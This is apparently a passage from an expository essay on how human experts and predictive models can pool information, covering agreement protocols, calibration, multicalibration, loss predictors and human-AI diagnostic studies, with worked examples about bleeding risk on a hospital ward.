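In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use this example to ask when agreement does imply accuracy. They prove that it does if the two people's information consists of substitutes, meaning that what one of them knows is worth less to somebody who already has the other's information. This must hold at the start and after any part of the information has been revealed. The blood types are complements, because the patient's type does not reduce the squared error on its own but reduces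 it by 0.25 for somebody who knows the bag's type.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the ward, knowing the history reduces the error by 0.01 on its own (from 0.21 to 0.20) and by 0.015 for someone who already knows the medication (from 0.13 to 0.115), so these facts are slight complements too. The nurse and the surgeon still pooled all their information, because each estimate revealed the fact it was based on.

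Squared error can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰. The squared difference is tiny, even though one estimate is 100 million times the other. The paper proves similar theorems for other measures, including relative entropy, under which this disagreement is large.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

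No doctor knows the correct prior probability of every combination of facts. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with conversation calibration, a condition that people and programs can realistically meet. A model and a human discuss a new case each day, taking turns to give an estimate until they agree, and then learn the outcome. If the human said 0.4 in one round and the model answered 0.6 in the next, the event must happen on 60% of the days with that exchange. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and for the human's answers as well as the model's.

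This is like the cross-calibration test for rival forecasters, applied to successive turns of a conversation. It doesn't require estimates to be right given the whole conversation, or given what the other party privately knows. A perfect reasoner with a correct prior would satisfy it automatically.

If both parties satisfy the condition over enough days, their estimates come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which matches Aaronson's result. With ε and δ at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. Their final estimates are more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger guaranteed gains. If the doctor names a treatment instead of giving numbers, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. With more than two parties, it is enough for one party to be calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of them with respect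 to that one.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that converts any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it is paired with. They still assume that the human also meets it, and the radiologists who treated CheXpert's predictions as independent evidence probably would not.

This result does not guarantee that the parties' predictions are informative. In the blood type example, if both parties say ½ every day, both are calibrated and they agree in the first exchange.

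### Matching the best linear rule

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee about what the parties agree on. Alice sees one set of features of each case, and Bob sees another. One might be a doctor who has noticed a patient's mood or smell, and the other a model trained on millions of records. They exchange only predictions, for a fixed number of rounds each day, and then learn the outcome. The aim is for the last prediction of the day to be about as accurate, over many days, as the best rule in some class of rules that use both sets of features. The main example is linear functions, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

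For this, the parties need a stronger condition than calibration. On days when Bob said 0.4 and Alice answered 0.6, for example, 0.6 must be right on average, and no linear function of Alice's features may have a lower squared error than her answer. Bob must meet the same condition with his features. Collina and colleagues call this condition no conversation swap regret. They show that each party can approximately achieve it by running a standard learning algorithm on its own data, with separate copies for different rounds and different messages from the other party.

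The proof starts with a round in which Alice and Bob nearly agree. In at least one of the K rounds, the share of days on which the new prediction differs from the previous one by ε or more is at most 1/(2Kε²), plus a term that shrinks as the number of days grows if the learning algorithms work well. With 500 rounds and ε at 0.1, the first term is 10%. Neither Alice nor Bob can use their own features to improve their own predictions, and the two sets of predictions are nearly the same, so there is a single list of predictions that neither can improve much alone.

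It remains to show that a linear function of all the features could not improve it much either. Consider the days on which the prediction was 0.4, and suppose that some linear function of both parties' features has a squared error lower than any constant prediction's by γ. Its covariance with the outcome must then be at least γ/2. A linear function is a sum of a part that uses Alice's features and a part that uses Bob's, so at least one of the parts must have a covariance of γ/4 or more. Scaled down suitably, that part alone beats every constant by at least

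γ² / (16C²)

where C, which is at least ½, limits the size of each part. If one party could make such an improvement, however, the predictions would violate the condition on that party. Collina and colleagues call the link between joint and individual improvements a weak learning condition. They prove that the square in the formula is unavoidable. In their example, each party sees a faint signal buried in noise, and subtracting one feature from the other cancels the noise.

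The parties keep talking after they agree because they may agree in the second round on one day and the tenth on another. A list that combines predictions from different rounds might not have the same property. Squared error can rise only slightly in later rounds, so the guarantee carries over to the last round.

The blood type example is consistent with this theorem. Neither bit is correlated with the outcome, so the best linear function of the two bits is the constant ½. The theorem therefore guarantees a squared error of about 0.25, which is what the nurse and the technician get. A rule that checks whether the types differ would have no error, but it isn't linear. If the comparison class included it, the weak learning condition would fail, because this joint rule beats the best constant by 0.25 and no rule that uses only one bit beats it at all. Collina and colleagues show that whenever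 the condition fails, there are predictions that a joint rule can improve but neither party can improve alone.

The linear benchmark is much more useful for the nurse and the surgeon. The best linear rule adds 0.6 for blood thinners and 0.2 for an earlier bleed, and its squared error is 0.12. The nurse alone has a squared error of 0.13, and using both facts in full lowers it to 0.115.

A single exchange of predictions is not always enough. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best predictors for Alice, for Bob and for both together are all linear, yet no formula that combines Alice's and Bob's separate predictions comes close to the joint predictor. This also limits methods that give a model an expert's judgment only once.

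The proven rate of improvement is very slow. Collina and colleagues let the number of rounds grow as T^(3/28), where T is the number of days, to balance the terms in the bound for linear functions. The bound on the average excess error then shrinks as T^(−1/56), ignoring logarithmic terms, so halving it takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many days. This is partly because the theorem allows an adversary to choose the cases. The bounds for the paper's simpler method, which applies to a fixed population, are also loose. With C at ½, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.1 on the training data could take 23 million rounds. The theorems show that exchanging predictions can work in principle, but they don't show that a short conversation on a ward will reach the linear benchmark.

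### Pooled facts and averaged errors

Groups can also judge better than their members without pooling any facts. If several people misread the same file in different ways, their average reading will be closer to the truth. Such a group still bases its judgment only on x, so a large enough class of tests covers it, unlike a group that pools outside facts.

Averaging is in fact a poor way to pool facts. The nurse and the surgeon make no errors in reading what they have, and their squared errors compare as follows:

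| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The program's 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Surgeon alone | 0.20 |
| Average of nurse and surgeon | 0.143 |
| Nurse alone | 0.13 |
| Nurse and surgeon after talking | 0.115 |

For a patient with both risk factors, the average of the two checkers' estimates is 0.55, but the true risk is 0.9. Each checker has a separate reason to worry, so the combined estimate should be higher than both individual estimates, but an average can't be higher than the larger of the two.

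*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical model to split forecasters' errors into bias, noise and missing information. The forecasts came from a four-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of participants. Thirty days before a question closed, averaging the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone lowered the expected squared error by a net 0.05 or so. Less noise lowered it by 0.07, while more bias and lost information raised it by 0.02.

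A more complex method, which assumes that some of the disagreement among forecasters reflects different knowledge, typically pushes the group's forecast further from ½ than the average of its members' forecasts. Only about half of its gain came from reducing noise, and the rest from less bias and more information. The information gain was larger close to the deadline, when attentive forecasters had picked up different news. But when nearly all the forecasters were on the same team and had already shared what they knew, the method did worse than one of the simple averages because it treated leftover noise as knowledge.

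Evidence from medicine mostly concerns errors that differ from person to person. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician could give a ranked list, and each model gave its five most likely diagnoses. A program matched different names for the same disease and added up the votes, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources that had done well on other cases.

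Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, groups of five physicians in 22%, and the models in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. When a model missed it, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five 55% to 65%. Adding one model to a physician or a group of physicians consistently improved the results, and either of the two best models helped more than another physician did. Adding physicians also improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

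Nobody in the study conferred, and the models received the same case descriptions as the physicians. The platform's editors had also confirmed that each description contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis. The gains therefore came from different errors and different medical training, not from private facts about the patient. Models tended to make the same mistakes, while physicians and models more often made different ones. Physicians' and models' misses still overlapped more than they would have by chance: the figures imply that the best model and a physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses had been unrelated.

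Pooling models without physicians has a similar effect. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models listed the correct diagnosis among their top five in 59% of cases on average, and groups of three did so in 75%. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians may now have less to add in a test where both read the same text. Zöller and colleagues warn that their gains are probably an upper bound for clinical practice, because editors may have chosen cases for educational value and left out many ordinary ones.

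Psychologists use tasks called hidden profiles to study how groups pool private facts. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the best choice becomes clear only when the group combines them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 such studies in 2012. According to *Consilience* (2026), their review showed that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on facts only one member knew. These groups also reached the correct answer significantly less often than groups whose members had all the facts from the start, according to the same summary.

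These groups could discuss anything, so their problem was not a restriction to exchanging estimates. Groups of language models reproduce many of the same failures, according to *Consilience*. To isolate the cause, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares a group's accuracy after discussion with that of a single model that has all the facts, on tasks that a single model can solve. If the group does worse, the members could have worked out the answer but did not get the necessary facts from one another.

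## Giving the checkers' knowledge to the model

A developer can add the facts that matter to the program's input instead of relying on checkers to pool them in conversation. If the ward's files had a column for blood thinners, the program could predict each group's true risk, and the nurse would lose her advantage. But often nobody has written down what a checker knows, and the hospital has only her verdict on whether a patient is in danger.

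### Using a verdict without the reasons

Alur, Raghavan and Shah show how to use such verdicts. Their method starts with a class of models that the hospital could realistically run. The developer divides the patients into sets so that, within each set, every model f in the class satisfies

| Cov(f(x), o) | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. Within such an indistinguishable set, the models' predictions have almost no linear relationship with the outcome. The ward's patients all have the same file, so they form a single set with α = 0. If the class contains only a few models, the developer can find the sets by grouping patients who get similar predictions from all of them. For larger classes, boosting does the same job.

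The developer then fits a straight line from the expert's judgment d to the outcome, separately in each set. Theorem 4.1 in the paper is the source of the guarantee mentioned earlier. In terms of mean squared error, for any model f in the class,

error of the line + 4 × Cov(o, d)² ≤ error of f + 2α

A model that is almost uncorrelated with the outcome can barely improve on predicting the set's average for everyone. The line improves on that average by Cov(o, d)² divided by the variance of d. Since d lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, so the improvement is at least 4 Cov(o, d)².

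The covariance term is therefore a minimum gain, and the real gain can be much larger. The anxious nurse from earlier puts the risk at 0.9 for patients on blood thinners and 0.6 for everyone else. The fitted line, 2d − 1.1, turns her answers into 0.7 and 0.1, which lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.13. The theorem guarantees a reduction of only 0.006 because her answers vary so little. If an expert's judgments have no covariance with the outcome, the line is flat and the judgments don't affect the prediction.

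The method also works with free text, such as clinical notes. A second model turns the text into a prediction, which replaces d. The guarantee then holds if no linear adjustment would noticeably improve that prediction.

### X-rays on which eight algorithms agreed

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the ground truth and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Over all 500 images, neither the algorithms nor the three radiologists did significantly better.

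On 148 of the images, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms reported the disease. The radiologists did not:

| | Diseased patients identified | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the disease and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the healthy patients but called the other 24 ill, and also cleared 17 patients who were ill. Those 41 errors compare with 42 for each algorithm, so replacing the algorithms with this radiologist would have prevented only one error. The radiologist's verdicts are more useful as evidence of how likely each patient is to have the disease. About 79% of the patients the radiologist called ill had the disease, compared with 49% of those the radiologist cleared.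 Predicting these two rates instead of 72% for everyone would lower the mean squared error on these patients from 0.203 to 0.187.

This gain comes from skill, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray. The algorithms are old, because the evaluation that supplied the data dates from 2021. If a newer model can tell these patients apart, adding it to the class would split the set, and the radiologists might have nothing left to contribute. The nurse would still have something to contribute alongside any model that reads only the ward's files.

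Another of the paper's experiments is closer to the nurse's situation. People looked at photographs of teams that had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The models received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A predictor built from small decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But among photographs that the predictor scored alike, people's guesses were still related to whether the team had succeeded. People could see details that the 33 features left out, though a model that received the whole image might have used those details too.

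In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the emergency patients they had earlier studied with ExpertTest, whose doctors could examine and question them. In a sample of 2,893 patients, sorting by the nine inputs to the bleeding score produced 669 groups, most of them too small to show whether a doctor's opinion helped. When the researchers required only that shallow decision trees be unable to predict the outcome within a group, seven groups were enough. A hospital can decide for each of the seven whether to ask a doctor or follow the score. However, this weaker requirement can only show that doctors add something to shallow trees, while ExpertTest covers every algorithm with the same inputs.

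### Calibrated numbers that mislead an informed user

In many hospitals the program only advises, and a doctor or nurse combines its number with her own impression. A calibrated number can mislead her. Suppose the ward's files now include a blood test. Half of the patients have a normal result and the same risks as before, so the program predicts 0.3 for them. The other half have an abnormal result and a risk of 0.4 whether or not they take blood thinners, so it predicts 0.4. Each prediction equals the average risk in its half. A third of each half takes blood thinners, and the nurse knows which patients do, but she sees only the program's number, not the test result.

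Among patients on blood thinners, the risk of a bleed is 0.7 when the program predicts 0.3, and 0.4 when it predicts 0.4. If extra donor blood is worth ordering whenever a bleed is more likely than not, the nurse should order it only for the patients with the lower prediction. A nurse is unlikely to guess this rule. A nurse who is more willing to order blood as the prediction rises can do no better than to order it for everyone on blood thinners. This is the right choice for 55% of them, while the best rule would be right for 65%.

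Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such cases exist even if the program predicts the true chance given the file, p*(x), and the user's own confidence rises with the risk. As a remedy, they propose aligning the program's confidence with the user's, so that whenever both are at least as high for one group of cases as for another, the event is at least as frequent in the first group. When the two are aligned, some rule that responds to both numbers in the natural direction is the best rule. If alignment fails by at most α, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, one such rule does at most 2.5α worse than the best rule.

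Multicalibration can produce alignment if the groups are the user's levels of confidence. The developer records how confident the user is before she sees the program's number and sorts past cases by that level. Within each level, the developer sorts the cases by the program's number into bins of equal size, then replaces each number with the frequency of the event in its bin. On the ward, the nurse's patients on blood thinners would now get 0.7 or 0.4, and the others 0.1 or 0.4. These numbers reflect the medication because her confidence does, although nobody entered it into the program. The method needs enough past cases at every level of confidence.

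Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in 15,063 judgments that other researchers had collected. People had dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognized cities or guessed incomes with an AI's advice. Their confidence rose with the AI's, whatever they had thought at first. People with the AI's advice beat the AI alone only at recognizing cities, the task where their confidence and the AI's were best aligned. But there were only four tasks, and many other differences between them could explain this result.

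*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but it gave each probability for one pile with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer. In the least aligned version, the game biased the sample so that players tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other.

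Players with a wrong first guess corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the better aligned versions. But those players also saw differently chosen cards, so alignment was not the only difference. The fairer comparison kept the least aligned version's cards and recalibrated the AI on the players' confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best final guess only about two percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

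Alignment may matter more to people who use a program for a long time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how fast a user can learn from experience when to act. If her own confidence has four levels and the program's has twelve, she may have to learn the right decision for each of the 48 combinations. Under perfect alignment, she needs only four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. Over T cases, the bound on her accumulated losses falls from the order of √(48T) to √(4T), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The analysis assumes that she learns the outcome of every case, whatever she decided.

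Users can also ignore the program's prediction for some patients. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that one predictor can serve many users who do this, provided each user's rule for when to follow it is a simple function of the file. This covers a doctor who overrides the prediction for everyone over 65, but not a nurse who overrides it for patients on blood thinners. Among the patients for whom she still follows it, the prediction is 0.3 but the risk is 0.1.

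### Predicting when the program will be wrong

A user might accept just a warning about which predictions to distrust. Gollakota and colleagues analyse loss predictors, programs that estimate how large another program's error will be on each case. A predicted probability p already implies such an estimate, because if p is correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For the bleeding program's 0.3, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A loss predictor is useful only if its estimates are more accurate than these.

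For squared error, one line of algebra shows what it takes to do so:

(o − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(o − p)

The left side is the amount by which the actual loss exceeds the program's own estimate. Unless p is ½, anyone who can predict this excess can also predict o − p, so the program is miscalibrated on cases they can identify. Gollakota and colleagues prove this and its converse. If a loss predictor lowers the mean squared error of the loss estimates by A, then there is a weight c, computed from the same information, for which E[c(o − p)] is at least A/2. Conversely, a suitably weighted calibration failure of size β yields a loss predictor that lowers the error by at least β².

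The nurse can predict the bleeding program's loss. The program's expected squared error is 0.37 for patients on blood thinners and 0.13 for the others, which averages to 0.21, the program's own estimate of its loss. The corresponding weight c is positive for patients on blood thinners and negative for the rest, so its sign identifies the two groups for which the prediction is wrong.

The factor 1 − 2p creates a blind spot at p = ½, where the squared error is exactly ¼ whether the event happens or not. In the blood type example, the nurse and the technician together could not improve on the program's estimate of its own loss, although they knew every outcome in advance. Auditors can avoid this by using several measures of loss with blind spots at different values of p.

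A loss predictor that reads only the file can find only faults that the developer could have corrected with the same file. One that also reads the medication chart can succeed even when the program already predicts p*(x). This could help a hospital that has bought a program it cannot retrain. But if the hospital can tell which predictions will be bad, it can also use the same weight c to improve them.

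Experiments on two sets of banking data agree with the theory. Loss predictors gained most on programs with large calibration errors in some subgroup, and almost nothing on well-calibrated ones. All the predictors had the same input as the program, so the experiments do not show how much outside features would add.

### What one party's information is worth to another

Before paying to collect a fact, a developer would want to know how much it would add to what the program already has. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define this for any decision with a measurable payoff. Let R(V) be the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has the information V. For somebody who already has the decisions D, the value of V is

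R(D and V) − R(D)

On the ward, with a payoff of 1 minus the squared error, combining the nurse's knowledge with the program's prediction raises the program's payoff by 0.08. The program's prediction adds nothing to the nurse's knowledge because it is always 0.3.

Real people may gain much less than an ideal decision-maker, so Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts what happens in practice. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI. Two of the six facts about each house had meaningless labels, so only a model could use them. One AI used only the four facts that people could interpret. The other used all six, with noise added to keep its accuracy about the same. The AI with all six facts reduced people's percentage errors by 6.2 points, and the other by 6.0. When the screen also highlighted the facts that added most to human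 judgment, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The extra information therefore helped very little until the screen showed people which facts added most to their own judgment.

In chest X-ray data, Guo and colleagues used blood tests as the outcome, which avoids judging radiologists by other radiologists' opinions. Combining radiologists' written reports with any of five image models gave more information about the outcome than either gave alone. In a study of fake videos, the researchers compared the value of decisions with the most that anyone could have achieved using all the available information. A model's predictions captured about 65% of that value, people's own judgments about 15%, and the decisions of people who saw the model's predictions only about 30%. For this task, passing the model's information to people lost more than half of it, which is a reason to send human judgments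 to the model instead.

### Programs that ask for what is missing

A program can also collect side information itself. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of one such system, MAI-DxO. Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and images at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead starts by choosing what to ask about the patient's history. It then orders tests, revises its hypotheses based on the results, and orders more tests if necessary. A simulated panel of clinical experts works out each step.

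*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has access to the case and reveals findings only on request. The human or AI making the diagnosis decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

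MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. The Korean article *"Better Than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026) reports that physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference works and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, but hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. A study is meant to test the system in a Boston hospital.

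The AI and the physicians both got their facts from the Gatekeeper, so the physicians had no side information. The results show that an AI can be much better than a generalist at deciding what to ask and interpreting the answers, but they don't show how much a doctor would add by seeing the patient in person.

Still, a system like this could address the nurse's objection by asking whether the patient takes blood thinners. The original bleeding program could not learn to ask, because its records never mentioned medication. A language model was trained on text about blood thinners, so it has the general knowledge needed to ask whether a particular patient takes them.

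Choosing questions by their immediate value can fail, though. In the blood type example, knowing one type is useless without the other, so a system that looks only one question ahead would ask for neither.

### What never gets into the input

All of these methods depend on somebody recording the checker's knowledge, verdict or answers, and they work less well when the records are incomplete. Suppose the new column lists only half of the 100 patients on blood thinners. The program can predict 0.7 for those 50. The other 250 patients include the 50 unlisted ones on blood thinners, so its best prediction for each of the 250 is 0.22. The nurse's advantage falls from 0.267 to 0.16, and the unlisted patients still get a prediction that is far too low.

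A fitted correction also depends on who gave the judgments. The line 2d − 1.1 works for the anxious nurse, but if a colleague takes over her shifts and correctly answers 0.7 or 0.1, the line turns those answers into 0.3 or −0.9. Alur, Raghavan and Shah list a changing population among the limits of their method, and one new staff member is enough to change the population.

Even complete records cover only the facts that somebody thought to collect. The chain rule for mutual information shows what remains for the next checker:

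I(O; Z₁, Z₂ | X) = I(O; Z₁ | X) + I(O; Z₂ | X, Z₁)

The uncertainty about whether a patient will bleed is 0.61 nats given the ward's files alone. The medication chart removes 0.19 nats, and the surgeon's knowledge of earlier bleeds removes another 0.04. A checker who has both facts still has an advantage of 0.1 over a program that has only the chart. If the developer also gives the program the history of bleeds, 0.38 nats remain, which later observations could reduce, such as someone noticing that a wound has started to ooze.

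Developers cannot give a program the outcome in advance, so a nurse who learns it a week later would still have an advantage of 0.23 over a program that has both the medication and the history.

### A check that is no longer independent

Adding a checker's knowledge to the program also makes the checker less useful as a check on it. Suppose the medication chart omits 10 of the 100 patients on blood thinners. A program that reads the chart predicts a risk of 0.13 for those 10, when their real risk is 0.7. A nurse who relies on the same chart will agree with it. Before the program could read the chart, she would at least have objected to its predictions for the other 90. Now only someone who has seen the patients' actual medicines can find the error.

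The same applies to errors of judgment. If the nurse and the program each miss one high-risk patient in ten, and their errors are unrelated, one high-risk patient in a hundred will get past both. If the program learned to repeat the nurse's verdicts, as many as one in ten could get past both.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI assistant's value usually lies in what it and the human know jointly, not in how well the AI performs alone. By that standard, giving the program the chart helps only patients whom nobody with the chart's information would have checked. It adds nothing for patients whom a nurse will assess anyway, because the program's predictions improve only to the level the nurse could already reach.

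Agreement between the nurse and the program can even do harm if she counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with CheXpert's predictions. Suppose she and the program both put a patient's risk at 0.7 because of blood thinners. If she started from the average risk of 0.3 and treated the two estimates as independent, she would arrive at 0.93.

A hospital could withhold the chart from the program so that the nurse remains an independent check, but every patient would then get a less accurate prediction. It would probably be better to let the program use the chart and give auditors a different source, for example by asking a random sample of patients to show their medicines. If the developer later adds that source to the program's input, the auditors will need another one.
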